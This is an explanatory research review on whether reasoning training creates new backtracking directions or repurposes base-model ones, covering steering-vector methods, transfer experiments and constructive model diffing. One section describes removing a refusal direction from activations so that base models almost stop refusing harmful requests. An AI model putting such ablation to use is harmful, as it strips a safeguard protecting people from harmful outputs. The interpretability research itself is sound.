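# Does reasoning training create new behavior directions or reuse those of the base model?

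## What counts as a new direction, and how steering can tell

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and train it further on problems in subjects such as mathematics and code. The best-known early reasoning models are OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025).

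The extra training changes how the text reads. A base model mostly moves forward from one step to the next. A reasoning model often stops partway, writes "Wait" or "Hmm", and drops its approach, which researchers call backtracking. It also goes back to check results, which they call verification. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary models from the same families on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences per answer (27.6 against 14.4), and a larger share of those sentences backtracked or expressed doubt. The shares of sentences that set up the problem or drew deductions were about the same in both groups.

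A model can develop this behavior without being asked to. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for a correct final answer and a required layout, with no constraint on the reasoning in between. One intermediate version stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. A longer version of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), tracks the use of the word "wait" over the whole training run. The word was rare early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

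Reasoning training may have given the network a new internal signal, something like "this line of reasoning is going badly". The base model may instead have already had that signal but not used it, or it may have been able to backtrack but rarely did so at a useful moment. All three possibilities lead to more "Wait" in the output, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the models rather than word counts.

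### Two ways to make a reasoning model

The kind of reinforcement learning (RL) relevant here trains a model on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. For each question, R1-Zero's training sampled 16 answers from the current model and scored them by fixed rules. Each answer's "advantage" was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so the update reinforces a "Wait" in a right answer whether or not it helped the model reach the answer.

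Distillation trains a model to reproduce reasoning text that a stronger model has written. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* states that these distilled models went through no RL stage. The names are confusing because all of these models are called R1, but they were trained differently. R1-Zero was trained with pure RL, R1 went through alternating rounds of supervised training and RL, and models with "R1-Distill" in their names learned by imitation only. Findings about the internals of a distilled model therefore show the effects of imitation.

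### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the network design behind all these models, keeps a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. Nothing else changes the stream, so it is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays until another layer cancels it, so a later layer can read a signal from a much earlier one.

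The vector has 1,536 numbers even in a model as small as Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction is a line through the space of such vectors along which some property seems to vary, so a vector's coordinate along the line measures how much of the property is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store many concepts this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three things people mean by it: that a simple classifier can read the concept off the activations, that pushing activations along the direction changes the output, and that an activation is a sum of such directions. The first can hold without the second, because a classifier may find a signal that no later layer uses. Steering doesn't need the full hypothesis. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), approximate linear structure is enough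 if adding a vector has predictable effects.

Reasoning training doesn't change the size of the residual stream, so every direction available in the reasoning model is also available in the base model. A direction can therefore be new only in how the model uses it. Training could change whether earlier layers write along the direction at the moments that matter, such as just before the model abandons a flawed step, whether later layers read it in a way that produces the behavior, or both. Much of the disagreement in this literature arises because some people say the base model "has" a direction when its earlier layers write along it, while others say so when its later layers read it.

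### Computing a steering vector and adding it

The usual way to find a candidate direction is the difference of means. Collect the activations at one layer over many pages of reasoning, mark the positions where the behavior occurs, and compute

v = (mean activation where the behavior occurs) − (mean activation over all positions)

Suppose activations have two dimensions and a text has six token positions. Backtracking occurs at two of them, with activations (4, 1) and (2, 3). The other four are (1, 1), (−1, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 2). The backtracking mean is (3, 2) and the overall mean is (1, 1.5), so v = (3, 2) − (1, 1.5) = (2, 0.5). Most of the difference lies along the first coordinate. Subtracting the mean of only the four ordinary positions, (0, 1.25), gives (3, 0.75), which points the same way but is 1.5 times as long. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't affect the direction, as long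 as every position counts equally.

Steering adds the vector back in while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a position, and α sets the strength. For an ordinary position with h = (0, 2) and α = 1.5, the steered activation is (3, 2.75). Steering raises the dot product with v from 1 to about 7.4, slightly above the value of 7 at the average backtracking position. On this one measure, the later layers now receive an input like those that precede real backtracking. A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction and should suppress the behavior. Because the length of v depends on the layer and the behavior, Venhoff and colleagues rescale each vector to the length of the average activation before they compare effects.

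The averaging step only finds correlations. If sentences before a "Wait" also tend to contain more equations, v will partly be an equation direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of contamination by factors that occur together in the data. The steering step makes the method an experiment because it changes the activation and leaves everything before it unchanged.

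To compare two models, researchers need a vector from each. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 prompts with the help of a language model and had a distilled reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer them. GPT-4o then marked the sentences that backtrack. The researchers ran the same text through both the reasoning model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and took the difference of means in each to get a reasoning-derived vector and a base-derived vector.

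The base-derived vector therefore records how the base model's activations differ near a point of backtracking when it processes a reasoning model's text rather than its own. This design is sensible because base models backtrack too rarely to supply many examples, and because using the same text for both models removes one obvious reason for the two vectors to differ. But it also means that a base model could "have" the direction by recognizing backtracking in text it reads, without ever backtracking in text it writes.

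### Four hypotheses and what each predicts

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) lists several competing accounts of what reasoning training adds, including new capabilities, repurposed representations and the benefit of more computation per answer. For internal directions, there are four possibilities.

(a) The direction is new. In the base model, no layer writes a signal along it that tracks backtracking, and no later layer turns such a signal into backtracking. Training created both the signal and the later layers' response to it.

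(b) Training gives an existing direction a new use by connecting it to the behavior. The base model's activations already vary along this direction in the right places, but its later layers use that information for something else or don't use it at all. Ward and colleagues call such a representation "repurposed", and this is how they interpret the one distilled model they tested.

(c) The direction and its effect on behavior both exist in the base model, and training teaches the model when to use them. Steering the base model along the direction makes it backtrack, but without steering, the direction is seldom active when backtracking would help. On this view, training supplies what the second Venhoff paper calls the "when" of reasoning, a learned rule for deploying single operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The paper calls the operations themselves the "what".

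(d) Training mostly changes format, or makes already likely answers more likely. If so, "Wait" is largely a stylistic habit that came along with correct answers, and the gains come from making solutions more likely that the base model would already produce in some attempts. DeepSeek's own account partly supports this view. Its base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers by OpenAI models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this exposure with letting the base model generate plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

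With two vectors and two models there are four steering experiments to run. The table gives the expected result of each.

| Hypothesis | Base-derived vector in base model | Base-derived vector in reasoning model | Reasoning-derived vector in base model | Reasoning-derived vector in reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New direction | No backtracking | No backtracking | No backtracking | Backtracking |
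| (b) Old direction, new use | No backtracking | Backtracking | No backtracking | Backtracking |
| (c) Old direction, old use, new timing | Backtracking | Backtracking | Backtracking | Backtracking |
| (d) Format or amplification | At most more marker words | At most more marker words | At most more marker words | At most more marker words |

The last column doesn't distinguish the first three hypotheses, since they all predict backtracking there. The new-direction and repurposing hypotheses differ only in what they predict for the base-derived vector in the reasoning model. If the direction is new, the base model's average difference will still yield a vector, because text near a "Wait" differs from other text in many ways, but steering with it should not cause backtracking. The repurposing and timing hypotheses differ in the base model, where steering should do nothing if training repurposed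 the direction, but should produce backtracking if training only taught the model when to use an existing skill.

A little algebra shows why. Let r be the direction in a model's activations that makes its later layers more likely to produce backtracking. For small α, steering with v has an effect of roughly α(r · v). With v = (2, 0.5) from the example above, a reasoning model with r = (1, 0) gets an effect of 2α. A base model with r = (−1, 4) gets α(−2 + 2) = 0 from the same vector, because its r is orthogonal to v. Venhoff and colleagues use the same approximation, with the gradient of the output change in place of r, to choose which layer to steer. The approximation fails for large α because later layers aren't linear, and a "no backtracking" result in the base model may then only mean that someone picked the wrong strength or layer.

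The prediction in the timing row assumes that the base model's signal rises somewhat near the points where a reasoning model backtracks, but too weakly to change what the base model writes. If the signal didn't rise there at all, averaging over those points would not find it, and the base-derived vector would fail even though the base model had the skill. A constant push also produces backtracking at every stage of a problem, whether or not it is useful. The hypothesis therefore predicts more backtracking in a steered base model, but not necessarily better answers unless the push is applied at the right moments.

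Steering is least able to rule out the format-or-amplification hypothesis. If the experimenter scores the output by counting "Wait", a vector that only raises the probability of that token could produce every result the timing hypothesis predicts. To tell the two hypotheses apart, the experimenter also has to check whether the text after "Wait" revises anything, whether accuracy changes, and whether the base model already reaches the same answers when sampled many times.

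Summaries of the field tend to conflate the middle two hypotheses. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that backtracking directions already exist in base models, and infers that base models inherently possess some reasoning abilities and that RL-trained models learn when to activate them. But repurposing also predicts that these directions already exist, and under that hypothesis the base model has only an ingredient of the ability.

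### Why the training method may change the answer

There is no reason to expect one hypothesis to hold for every reasoning model, and the two training methods give some reason to expect otherwise. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set their objectives side by side. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives output y to prompt x, and E for an average:

Supervised loss = −E[log π(y|x)], with y from a fixed outside source

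RL loss = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y from the model itself

In distillation the outside source is the teacher, and A is the advantage from the RL procedure above. The important difference is that in RL, y comes from the model itself. RL can only reweight outputs that the model produces, so at the start of training a behavior must have some real probability in the base model before a reward can strengthen it. That probability can be small. R1-Zero's run drew 512 outputs per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. A useful kind of revision that occurred in one output in a thousand would show up more than 5,000 times even if its rate never rose, but one that occurred once in a billion probably wouldn't show up at all. This makes it more likely that RL changes when the model uses its old skills, or simply amplifies them.

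Distillation has no such filter. If the teacher's text has "Wait" where the student gives it a probability of one in ten thousand, the loss at that token is about 9.2, compared with 0.7 for a token at even odds. Training then pushes hard to raise that probability, whether or not the student would ever have written the word. Venhoff and colleagues offer this intuition for expecting a difference: the teacher may use reasoning operations that the student lacks, so the student has to change its own internal mechanisms to imitate them. This makes new directions and new uses for old ones more plausible, but neither is necessary. If the student already has a suitable direction, using it may be the easiest way to imitate the teacher.

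I would hold this argument only tentatively, because RL samples from the current model rather than the original base, so thousands of small steps can carry the model a long way. It is also not settled that the source of the text is what matters. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in distillation by varying only whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, while the teacher supplied the target probabilities. The learning rate had much more influence than the source of the text on how much the student forgot and how many of its weights changed. Both papers also measure outputs and weights, but a model's outputs can stay close to those of its base while its later layers respond differently to an existing direction.

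## Moving backtracking vectors between a base model and its reasoning version

The first steering experiments on backtracking each used vectors within a single model. In June 2025 Venhoff and colleagues extracted vectors for several reasoning behaviors from three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and added each vector back into the model it came from. To choose the behaviors, they compared 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o and settled on six labels: setting up the problem, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking.

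GPT-4o then applied these labels to the distilled models' answers to 500 tasks, ranging from spatial puzzles to scientific reasoning. Its instructions defined backtracking as the point where the model "decides to change its approach". In one example from the paper, a model answers a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. It first suggests a city without residential buildings, notes that this doesn't quite fit, and then writes "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities". GPT-4o labelled that last sentence as backtracking. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4o missed some cases and applied some labels wrongly.

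For each behavior, the researchers took the difference of means, averaging over the labelled passage (up to 10 tokens) and the token just before it, where the model switches. They used the gradient estimate mentioned earlier to choose the layer, leaving out early layers whose vectors mostly encoded particular words. For backtracking, this gave layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model, layer 17 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and layer 29 of 48 in the larger one.

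On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of tokens in backtracking passages, and subtracting it reduced that share. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing worked the same way. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a chart, so it is better evidence for whether the shares rose or fell than for how much they changed. Vectors for different behaviors mostly pointed in different directions, although those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar.

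This case uses a reasoning-derived vector in a reasoning model. Of the four cases above, it is the only one where the new-direction, repurposing and timing hypotheses all predict the same result.

### The four transfer results

Ward and colleagues ran all four experiments in July 2025 on Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. They took activations from the 300 labelled traces described earlier, in a window from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence.

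Because a transformer reads from left to right, activations in the earlier window cannot depend on a "Wait" that comes later. A vector computed from them can only reflect what tends to come before a change of approach, whereas one computed at the "Wait" itself would partly encode that word. When the researchers varied the window and the steering strength in the reasoning model, vectors from the earlier window produced more backtracking than vectors with no offset. They also tried all 32 layers and found steering most effective around layer 10, close to the layer 12 that Venhoff and colleagues had chosen for the same model by a different method.

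Their measure of backtracking is a word count:

b = (number of words that are "wait" or "hmm") / (number of words in the trace)

A 500-word trace with six uses of "wait" and two of "hmm" scores 8/500, or 0.016.

In the reasoning model, both vectors raised this score about equally. In the base model, neither vector produced backtracking at any strength shown. Ward, Lin and colleagues call this "weird" in a summary on the forum LessWrong. Their base-derived vector comes entirely from the base model's activations, yet it makes only the reasoning model backtrack.

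The repurposing hypothesis, (b), predicts this pattern. Under that hypothesis, the base model already represents some concept relevant to backtracking, but only the reasoning model has learned to use it.

An earlier workshop abstract, titled *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, did not mention the failure in the base model. The later version reports it and changes "Mechanisms" in the title to "Representations". The new word fits the evidence better, because a mechanism for backtracking would include the later layers' response, which seems to be missing from the base model.

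### How similar the two vectors are

The base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here the angle is about 42 degrees, and about 55% (0.74²) of the squared length of either vector lies along the other.

This is very high compared with chance. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar range for random directions in another model, 0 ± 0.02. But chance is a weak standard because the reasoning model started as a copy of the base model and both processed the same text, so almost any difference of means should be similar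 in the two. A better comparison would be the similarity between the two models' vectors for some unrelated behavior.

Cosine similarity also does not reliably predict what a vector does. The same 2026 study found a vector that steered successfully on other datasets even though it did not point the same way as those datasets' own vectors. It also found a model whose vectors were moderately aligned but had no effect. The steering results are therefore the main evidence for a shared direction, and the cosine similarity is supporting evidence.

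### How much the failure in the base model proves

The choice between the repurposing and timing explanations depends on the base model's failure to backtrack, which could have several causes. One possibility is that the steering was applied at the wrong layer. The published layer-by-layer results cover only the reasoning model, so the base model might respond at a layer other than 10.

A more serious worry is that the word count could miss backtracking. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced where models get the word "wait". Of 18 RL runs that started from base models without the habit of writing it, only one produced a model that picked it up. Of 14 models made by fine-tuning such base models on reasoning traces, 13 did. The distilled Llama model writes it about 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens. So models largely learn to write "wait" from the text they imitate, and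 Llama-3.1-8B was never fine-tuned on reasoning traces. If steering made it abandon an approach, it might write "However" or "Let's try another method", and the score would stay at zero.

Ward and colleagues compared their word count with GPT-4o's labels, but only on text from the reasoning model. Without steering, GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences flagged by the count as backtracking (precision), and the count flagged 65% of the sentences GPT-4o labeled as backtracking (recall). At the highest steering strength in the comparison, precision fell to 48% while recall was nearly unchanged at 63%, so strong steering produces more "Wait" sentences that GPT-4o doesn't label as backtracking.

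Multiplying the number of flagged sentences by precision and dividing by recall gives a rough estimate of how many sentences GPT-4o would label as backtracking. The ratio of precision to recall falls from about 0.98 without steering to about 0.76 at the highest steering strength, so a tenfold rise in flagged sentences would correspond to about a 7.8-fold rise in backtracking by GPT-4o's standard. The word count therefore exaggerates the effect in the reasoning model but doesn't create it. When the researchers judged the sentences themselves, they accepted about 83% of the flagged ones as real backtracking and found that GPT-4o sometimes labeled backtracking as uncertainty.

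The four results are strong evidence against a wholly new direction, and weaker evidence that training repurposes an existing direction rather than only changing when the model uses it. Strengthening the second conclusion would require people to read the steered base model's output and look for changes of approach, however they are worded.

### Controls

A large enough push in any direction might make a reasoning model hesitate. To test this, Ward and colleagues compared the base-derived vector with five other changes to the reasoning model's activations:

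- adding the model's overall mean activation;
- adding random Gaussian noise;
- adding to each activation a scaled copy of itself, which makes it larger without changing its direction;
- adding a vector for deduction;
- adding a vector for setting up the problem.

The backtracking vector raised the use of "Wait" far more than any of these. The deduction and set-up vectors are the most informative comparison because they come from the same kind of labelled reasoning text. Their weak effect shows that a difference-of-means vector taken from a reasoning trace doesn't automatically cause backtracking.

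Random noise also raised the use of "Wait" somewhat, and the researchers' impression was that the text stayed coherent and backtracked more. The reasoning model may have learned to hesitate when its activations are unusual, in which case a small part of the vector's effect could come simply from disturbing the activations. The researchers left this possibility for later work.

The shared ancestry of the two models also does not guarantee that a vector will transfer. Liu and Sreedhar (*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*) took directions for cognitive biases, such as neglecting base rates, from ordinary chat models and added them to reasoning models of the same architecture. One pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the same distilled Llama model. A direction that controlled the chat model did not transfer cleanly. The method and behavior differed from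 those in the backtracking work, but the result makes the success of the base-derived backtracking vector less trivial than it might look.

### Does the vector just add the word "wait"?

If the vector simply made "wait" a more likely next word, we would learn little about reasoning from it. Ward and colleagues checked this with a method called the logit lens. At the end of a transformer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The resulting scores show which tokens the vector would promote through its direct effect on the output.

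Their score averages the result over the relevant tokens:

s(v) = average of (W v)ᵢ over all tokens i that contain "wait" or "but"

W is the unembedding matrix, and (W v)ᵢ is how much v adds to token i's logit. If the vocabulary had three such tokens and v changed their logits by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the score would be 0. The word list differs from the one in the steering metric, which counts "hmm" instead of "but".

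The base-derived vector from layer 10 has no substantial positive score with either the base model's or the reasoning model's unembedding matrix. Vectors from later layers do score positively, but they are worse at causing backtracking. So the best steering vector makes "wait" more likely through its effect on the reasoning model's later layers, not by encoding the word directly.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) give an example of the more superficial kind of vector in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They computed one direction from the difference between answers that a model goes on to question and answers that it accepts. The logit lens maps the questioning end of that direction to words such as "However" and "But".

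### What the direction might represent

Ward and colleagues projected the reasoning model's activations onto the direction and found that it was active almost everywhere in the text, rather than specifically before each "Wait". The direction was often active without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked while the direction was inactive.

This is compatible with a real difference in averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the projection has a mean of 0.3 before backtracking and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and that 2% of sentences backtrack. A projection above 1 would occur before 24% of backtracking sentences and 16% of the others. Such a projection would raise the probability of backtracking only from 2% to about 3%. Averaging over hundreds of traces would still recover the direction, but the direction would be nearly useless for detecting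 individual cases of backtracking.

The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They note that steering works at moderate strengths but not at small ones, as expected if a single signal had to substitute for several. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also points to more than one signal, since its crosscoder analysis of the same two models found a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait".

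The meaning of the direction is unknown. Uncertainty is the obvious candidate, because Venhoff and colleagues found that their vectors for uncertainty and backtracking were similar, but the team's tests of this idea were inconclusive.

More recent work by Cheng and colleagues makes the idea more plausible. They studied three reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they appended a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence vector as the difference in mean activations between high and low ratings. They then added or subtracted this vector at the end of a proposed answer and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word. Adding the vector lowered the probability by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36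 to 42 points.

That effect is about as strong as the effect of the direction computed from questioned and accepted answers, even though the two directions are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.03 in the relevant layers. The direction computed from answers, however, hardly changed the models' stated confidence. A general signal such as confidence can therefore drive backtracking without being specific to it, which is the kind of concept that Ward and colleagues propose. But Cheng and colleagues tested no base models, and nobody has shown that their direction is the same as the one in the Llama pair.

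### The precedent of refusal

Researchers had already moved vectors between base models and their fine-tuned versions to study how chat models refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post from September 2024, is the closest precedent, but its results differ from those for backtracking.

The post covers three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions. Without steering, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. The researchers computed a refusal direction in each model, as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, and added it to the base models. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the direction raised refusals above 88%, whether it came from the base model or the chat model. The added direction also made the base models refuse harmless requests.

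They also tried removing the direction. For an activation c and a refusal direction r of length 1, they replaced c with

c′ = c − (c · r)r

which leaves nothing along r. This almost entirely stopped the Qwen and Gemma base models from refusing. It is a stronger test than adding a vector, because it shows that the base models depended on the direction for the refusals they already produced. For refusal in these two models, then, the direction and its effect on behavior both existed before chat training, which fits the timing hypothesis, or simple strengthening, much better than repurposing.

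LLaMA 1 7B was different. Adding the vectors still produced refusals, but with the vector from the base model, the model often said it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing harmful requests. In Vicuna, its chat version, removing the direction from the chat model stopped these refusals, but removing the one from the base model didn't.

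One possible reason is that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after the release of ChatGPT, so their web text may contain ChatGPT's refusals, while LLaMA 1's data is older. The post leaves this open, since LLaMA 1 is also less capable. In a comment below it, one author adds that Pythia 12B, trained on an older public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests, so some refusal can arise without such text.

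The same explanation could account for the contrast with backtracking. Refusals are common in ordinary writing, where people often say they can't help with something. False starts are much rarer because writers usually delete them before sharing the text. Llama-3.1-8B came out in July 2024, before the first well-known reasoning models, so its training data probably contained few reasoning traces like theirs. It may have learned to detect when an argument is going wrong without seeing many examples of writers stopping and starting again.

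### Evidence from other pairs of models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have repeated the full four-way test on another pair of models. In the closest study, which slightly predates that test, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (*From Emergence to Control*, 2025) compared a small Qwen2.5 model with a distilled reasoning model and reached a more favorable view of what base models can do.

The base model reflected on its own work in 0.6% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems. When it continued the distilled model's reasoning from the point where that model had written "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. Given suitable text, this base model can move from a doubtful argument to explicitly rechecking it, although the borrowed text may also have prompted it to imitate the distilled model's style.

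Next they computed a reflection vector from the last token before "wait", using the same tokens in passages without reflection as the comparison. Their steering formula is unusual:

h′ = h + αv(h · v)

The size of the push depends on h · v, the amount of the signal already present. When h · v is zero, there is no push, and when it is negative, the push reverses direction. Scaling the push this way amplifies the model's own signal and so preserves some of its timing, unlike the constant push that Ward and colleagues used.

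With this method, Qwen2.5 7B went from 44.8% to 56.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and its answers became about twice as long. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 16.2% to 14.8%. The mathematics gain suggests that base-derived vectors can help a base model, which would favor the timing hypothesis for Qwen. But the steering results include accuracy and length, not how often the steered base model reflected. Longer answers could improve accuracy for other reasons, such as more complete calculations, so these results don't contradict the failure in Llama.

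Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, studied the same Llama pair by modelling each chain of thought as a sequence of a few hidden states, with one activation per sentence. The probability of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next was 0.70 in the base model and 0.82 in the distilled one. In all four pairs they studied, the reasoning model also moved between states less randomly. These findings agree with the idea that training changes how a model uses its internal signals over time, although the study did not move backtracking vectors between models.

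### A distilled model, not one trained with RL

Ward and colleagues steered a distilled Llama model, so their study shows what imitation did to that one model, although their summary introduces backtracking as something that emerges in RL-trained models such as DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues had also tested only distilled models, and they described models trained with rewards as an open question.

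Some evidence suggests that the difference between RL and distillation matters. In their later work with hybrid models, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL-trained and distilled models learn fundamentally different things. In the two models whose training included RL, Cheng and colleagues found that activity along their confidence direction correlated with whether the model accepted its answer (0.49 and 0.64). They found no correlation in the distilled model (0.00), but they compared only three models, so the gap could have other causes.

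The OLMo-3 family would allow a direct test, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Kou and colleagues found that the 7B model wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after a second stage, whose data included reasoning traces. RL applied directly to the finished base model raised it from about 5 to more than 12. Moving backtracking vectors between these checkpoints would show whether the base model starts to respond to the vectors after training on reasoning traces, and whether RL changes that response further.

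## Rebuilding a reasoning model by steering its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason*, Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild whole reasoning models, rather than transfer a single behavior such as backtracking, by steering their base models without changing any weights. They tested nine pairs of models, some trained with RL and some distilled, and compared each rebuilt model's accuracy with the real one's. They concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

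Venhoff and colleagues call the method constructive model diffing. It separates the differences between two models into "mechanisms" and "heuristics". A mechanism is a steering vector that makes the base model carry out one kind of reasoning step, such as a calculation. The heuristics determine which mechanism to use at each moment, and they come from the reasoning model. In the resulting hybrid, the base model generates the text, and the reasoning model processes that text to determine when to steer.

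If the timing hypothesis is right, the hybrid should perform almost as well as the reasoning model, because the base model lacks only the timing. If the new-direction or repurposing hypothesis is right, the hybrid should perform worse than that, because the base model's later layers don't yet turn the relevant signals into reasoning.

The method and the claim both changed between the first version, from October 2025, and the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The description below covers the ICML version.

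### Sorting sentences into kinds of reasoning

The researchers first needed a list of the kinds of steps each reasoning model takes. They collected reasoning traces on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects, and split them into 430,122 sentences. For each sentence they averaged the reasoning model's activations at one layer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features:

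z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the average activation for a sentence. The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the three highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec uses those three features to compute x̂, an approximation of x, and training minimizes the squared error between the two.

Most SAEs for language models have thousands of features. These have only 5 to 15, so each feature has to cover a broad class of sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini read example sentences for each feature and wrote a title and description. For the smallest model, the titles included "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Stating Known Equations" and "Answer Declarations".

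Some of the categories describe a subject rather than a kind of reasoning. For example, the smallest model has one called "Legal Findings and Conclusions". For a 7-billion-parameter model, a human annotator wrote titles for all 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's. The two sets of titles fully agreed on eight categories, partly agreed on six and disagreed on one. The annotator's titles tended to describe the content where o4-mini's described an operation. For example, the annotator wrote "Calculate physical properties" for a category that o4-mini had titled "Applying Known Formulas".

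The researchers also trained the same SAE five times from different random starting points. On average, 93% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But they also note that features within a single SAE often have cosine similarities near 1, which would make such counterparts easy to find and therefore weak evidence that the features are stable across runs.

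### Training one vector per category

To train the vectors, the researchers had the reasoning model answer 9,794 questions, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. They then ran the base model on the same text and, at each position, compared its most likely next token with the token the reasoning model had written. They used each position where the two differed as a training example and assigned it a category with the SAE.

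Steering changes the base model's activation h at such a position to

h′ = h + α(h, c) V_c

where c is the category, V_c is the vector for that category, and α(h, c) is a strength of zero or more. A small network computes the strength from h. Training adjusts the vectors and this network to make the reasoning model's token more likely, while the base model's weights stay fixed.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The base model is about to state an answer, but the reasoning model would continue with another calculation. The SAE scores restating the problem at 0.4, calculating at 2.1 and declaring an answer at 0.9, so the category is calculating. If the base model's activation is h = (0, 2), the calculation vector is (1, −0.5) and the strength is 2, the steered activation is (2, 1). Training rewards the vector if this makes the base model more likely to begin the calculation.

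The backtracking vectors in the previous section were computed from differences between average activations. The vectors here are trained, and training searches for any direction in the base model that makes the desired tokens more likely. Success shows that the base model's later layers can turn some added vector into the right kind of text, but not that its earlier layers ever produce such a vector themselves.

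The vectors make up only a small part of what training adds. For a model with 1,536 numbers in its residual stream and 15 categories, the vectors contain 23,040 numbers, while the first layer of the strength network alone contains 786,432. But the strength network can only scale a vector up or down, not change its direction for each problem, so it has little room to store solutions.

Results varied between training runs, so for each pair the researchers trained three sets of vectors and kept the one that did best on 788 validation questions. None of the problems in their MATH benchmarks appeared in the training data.

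### Running the hybrid

When the hybrid answers a question, the base model generates the text and the reasoning model processes the same text. As long as both models predict the same next token, the base model continues without steering. When their predictions differ, the reasoning model's SAE selects a category, and the corresponding vector steers the base model.

The paper illustrates this with a problem that asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The unsteered base model (Qwen2.5-32B) gives a wrong answer. The hybrid first reports that some code has found a maximum of 1, then writes that this "seems to be an underestimation" and checks by hand. It tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gets the correct answer, 17.

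Steering affected about 12% of the tokens in this answer and used six categories, mainly calculation and breaking the problem into parts. None of the six covers verification or backtracking. The example shows a steered base model questioning its own result, but it doesn't isolate a vector for that behavior.

### How much of the gap the hybrids close

The main measure is gap recovery:

gap recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

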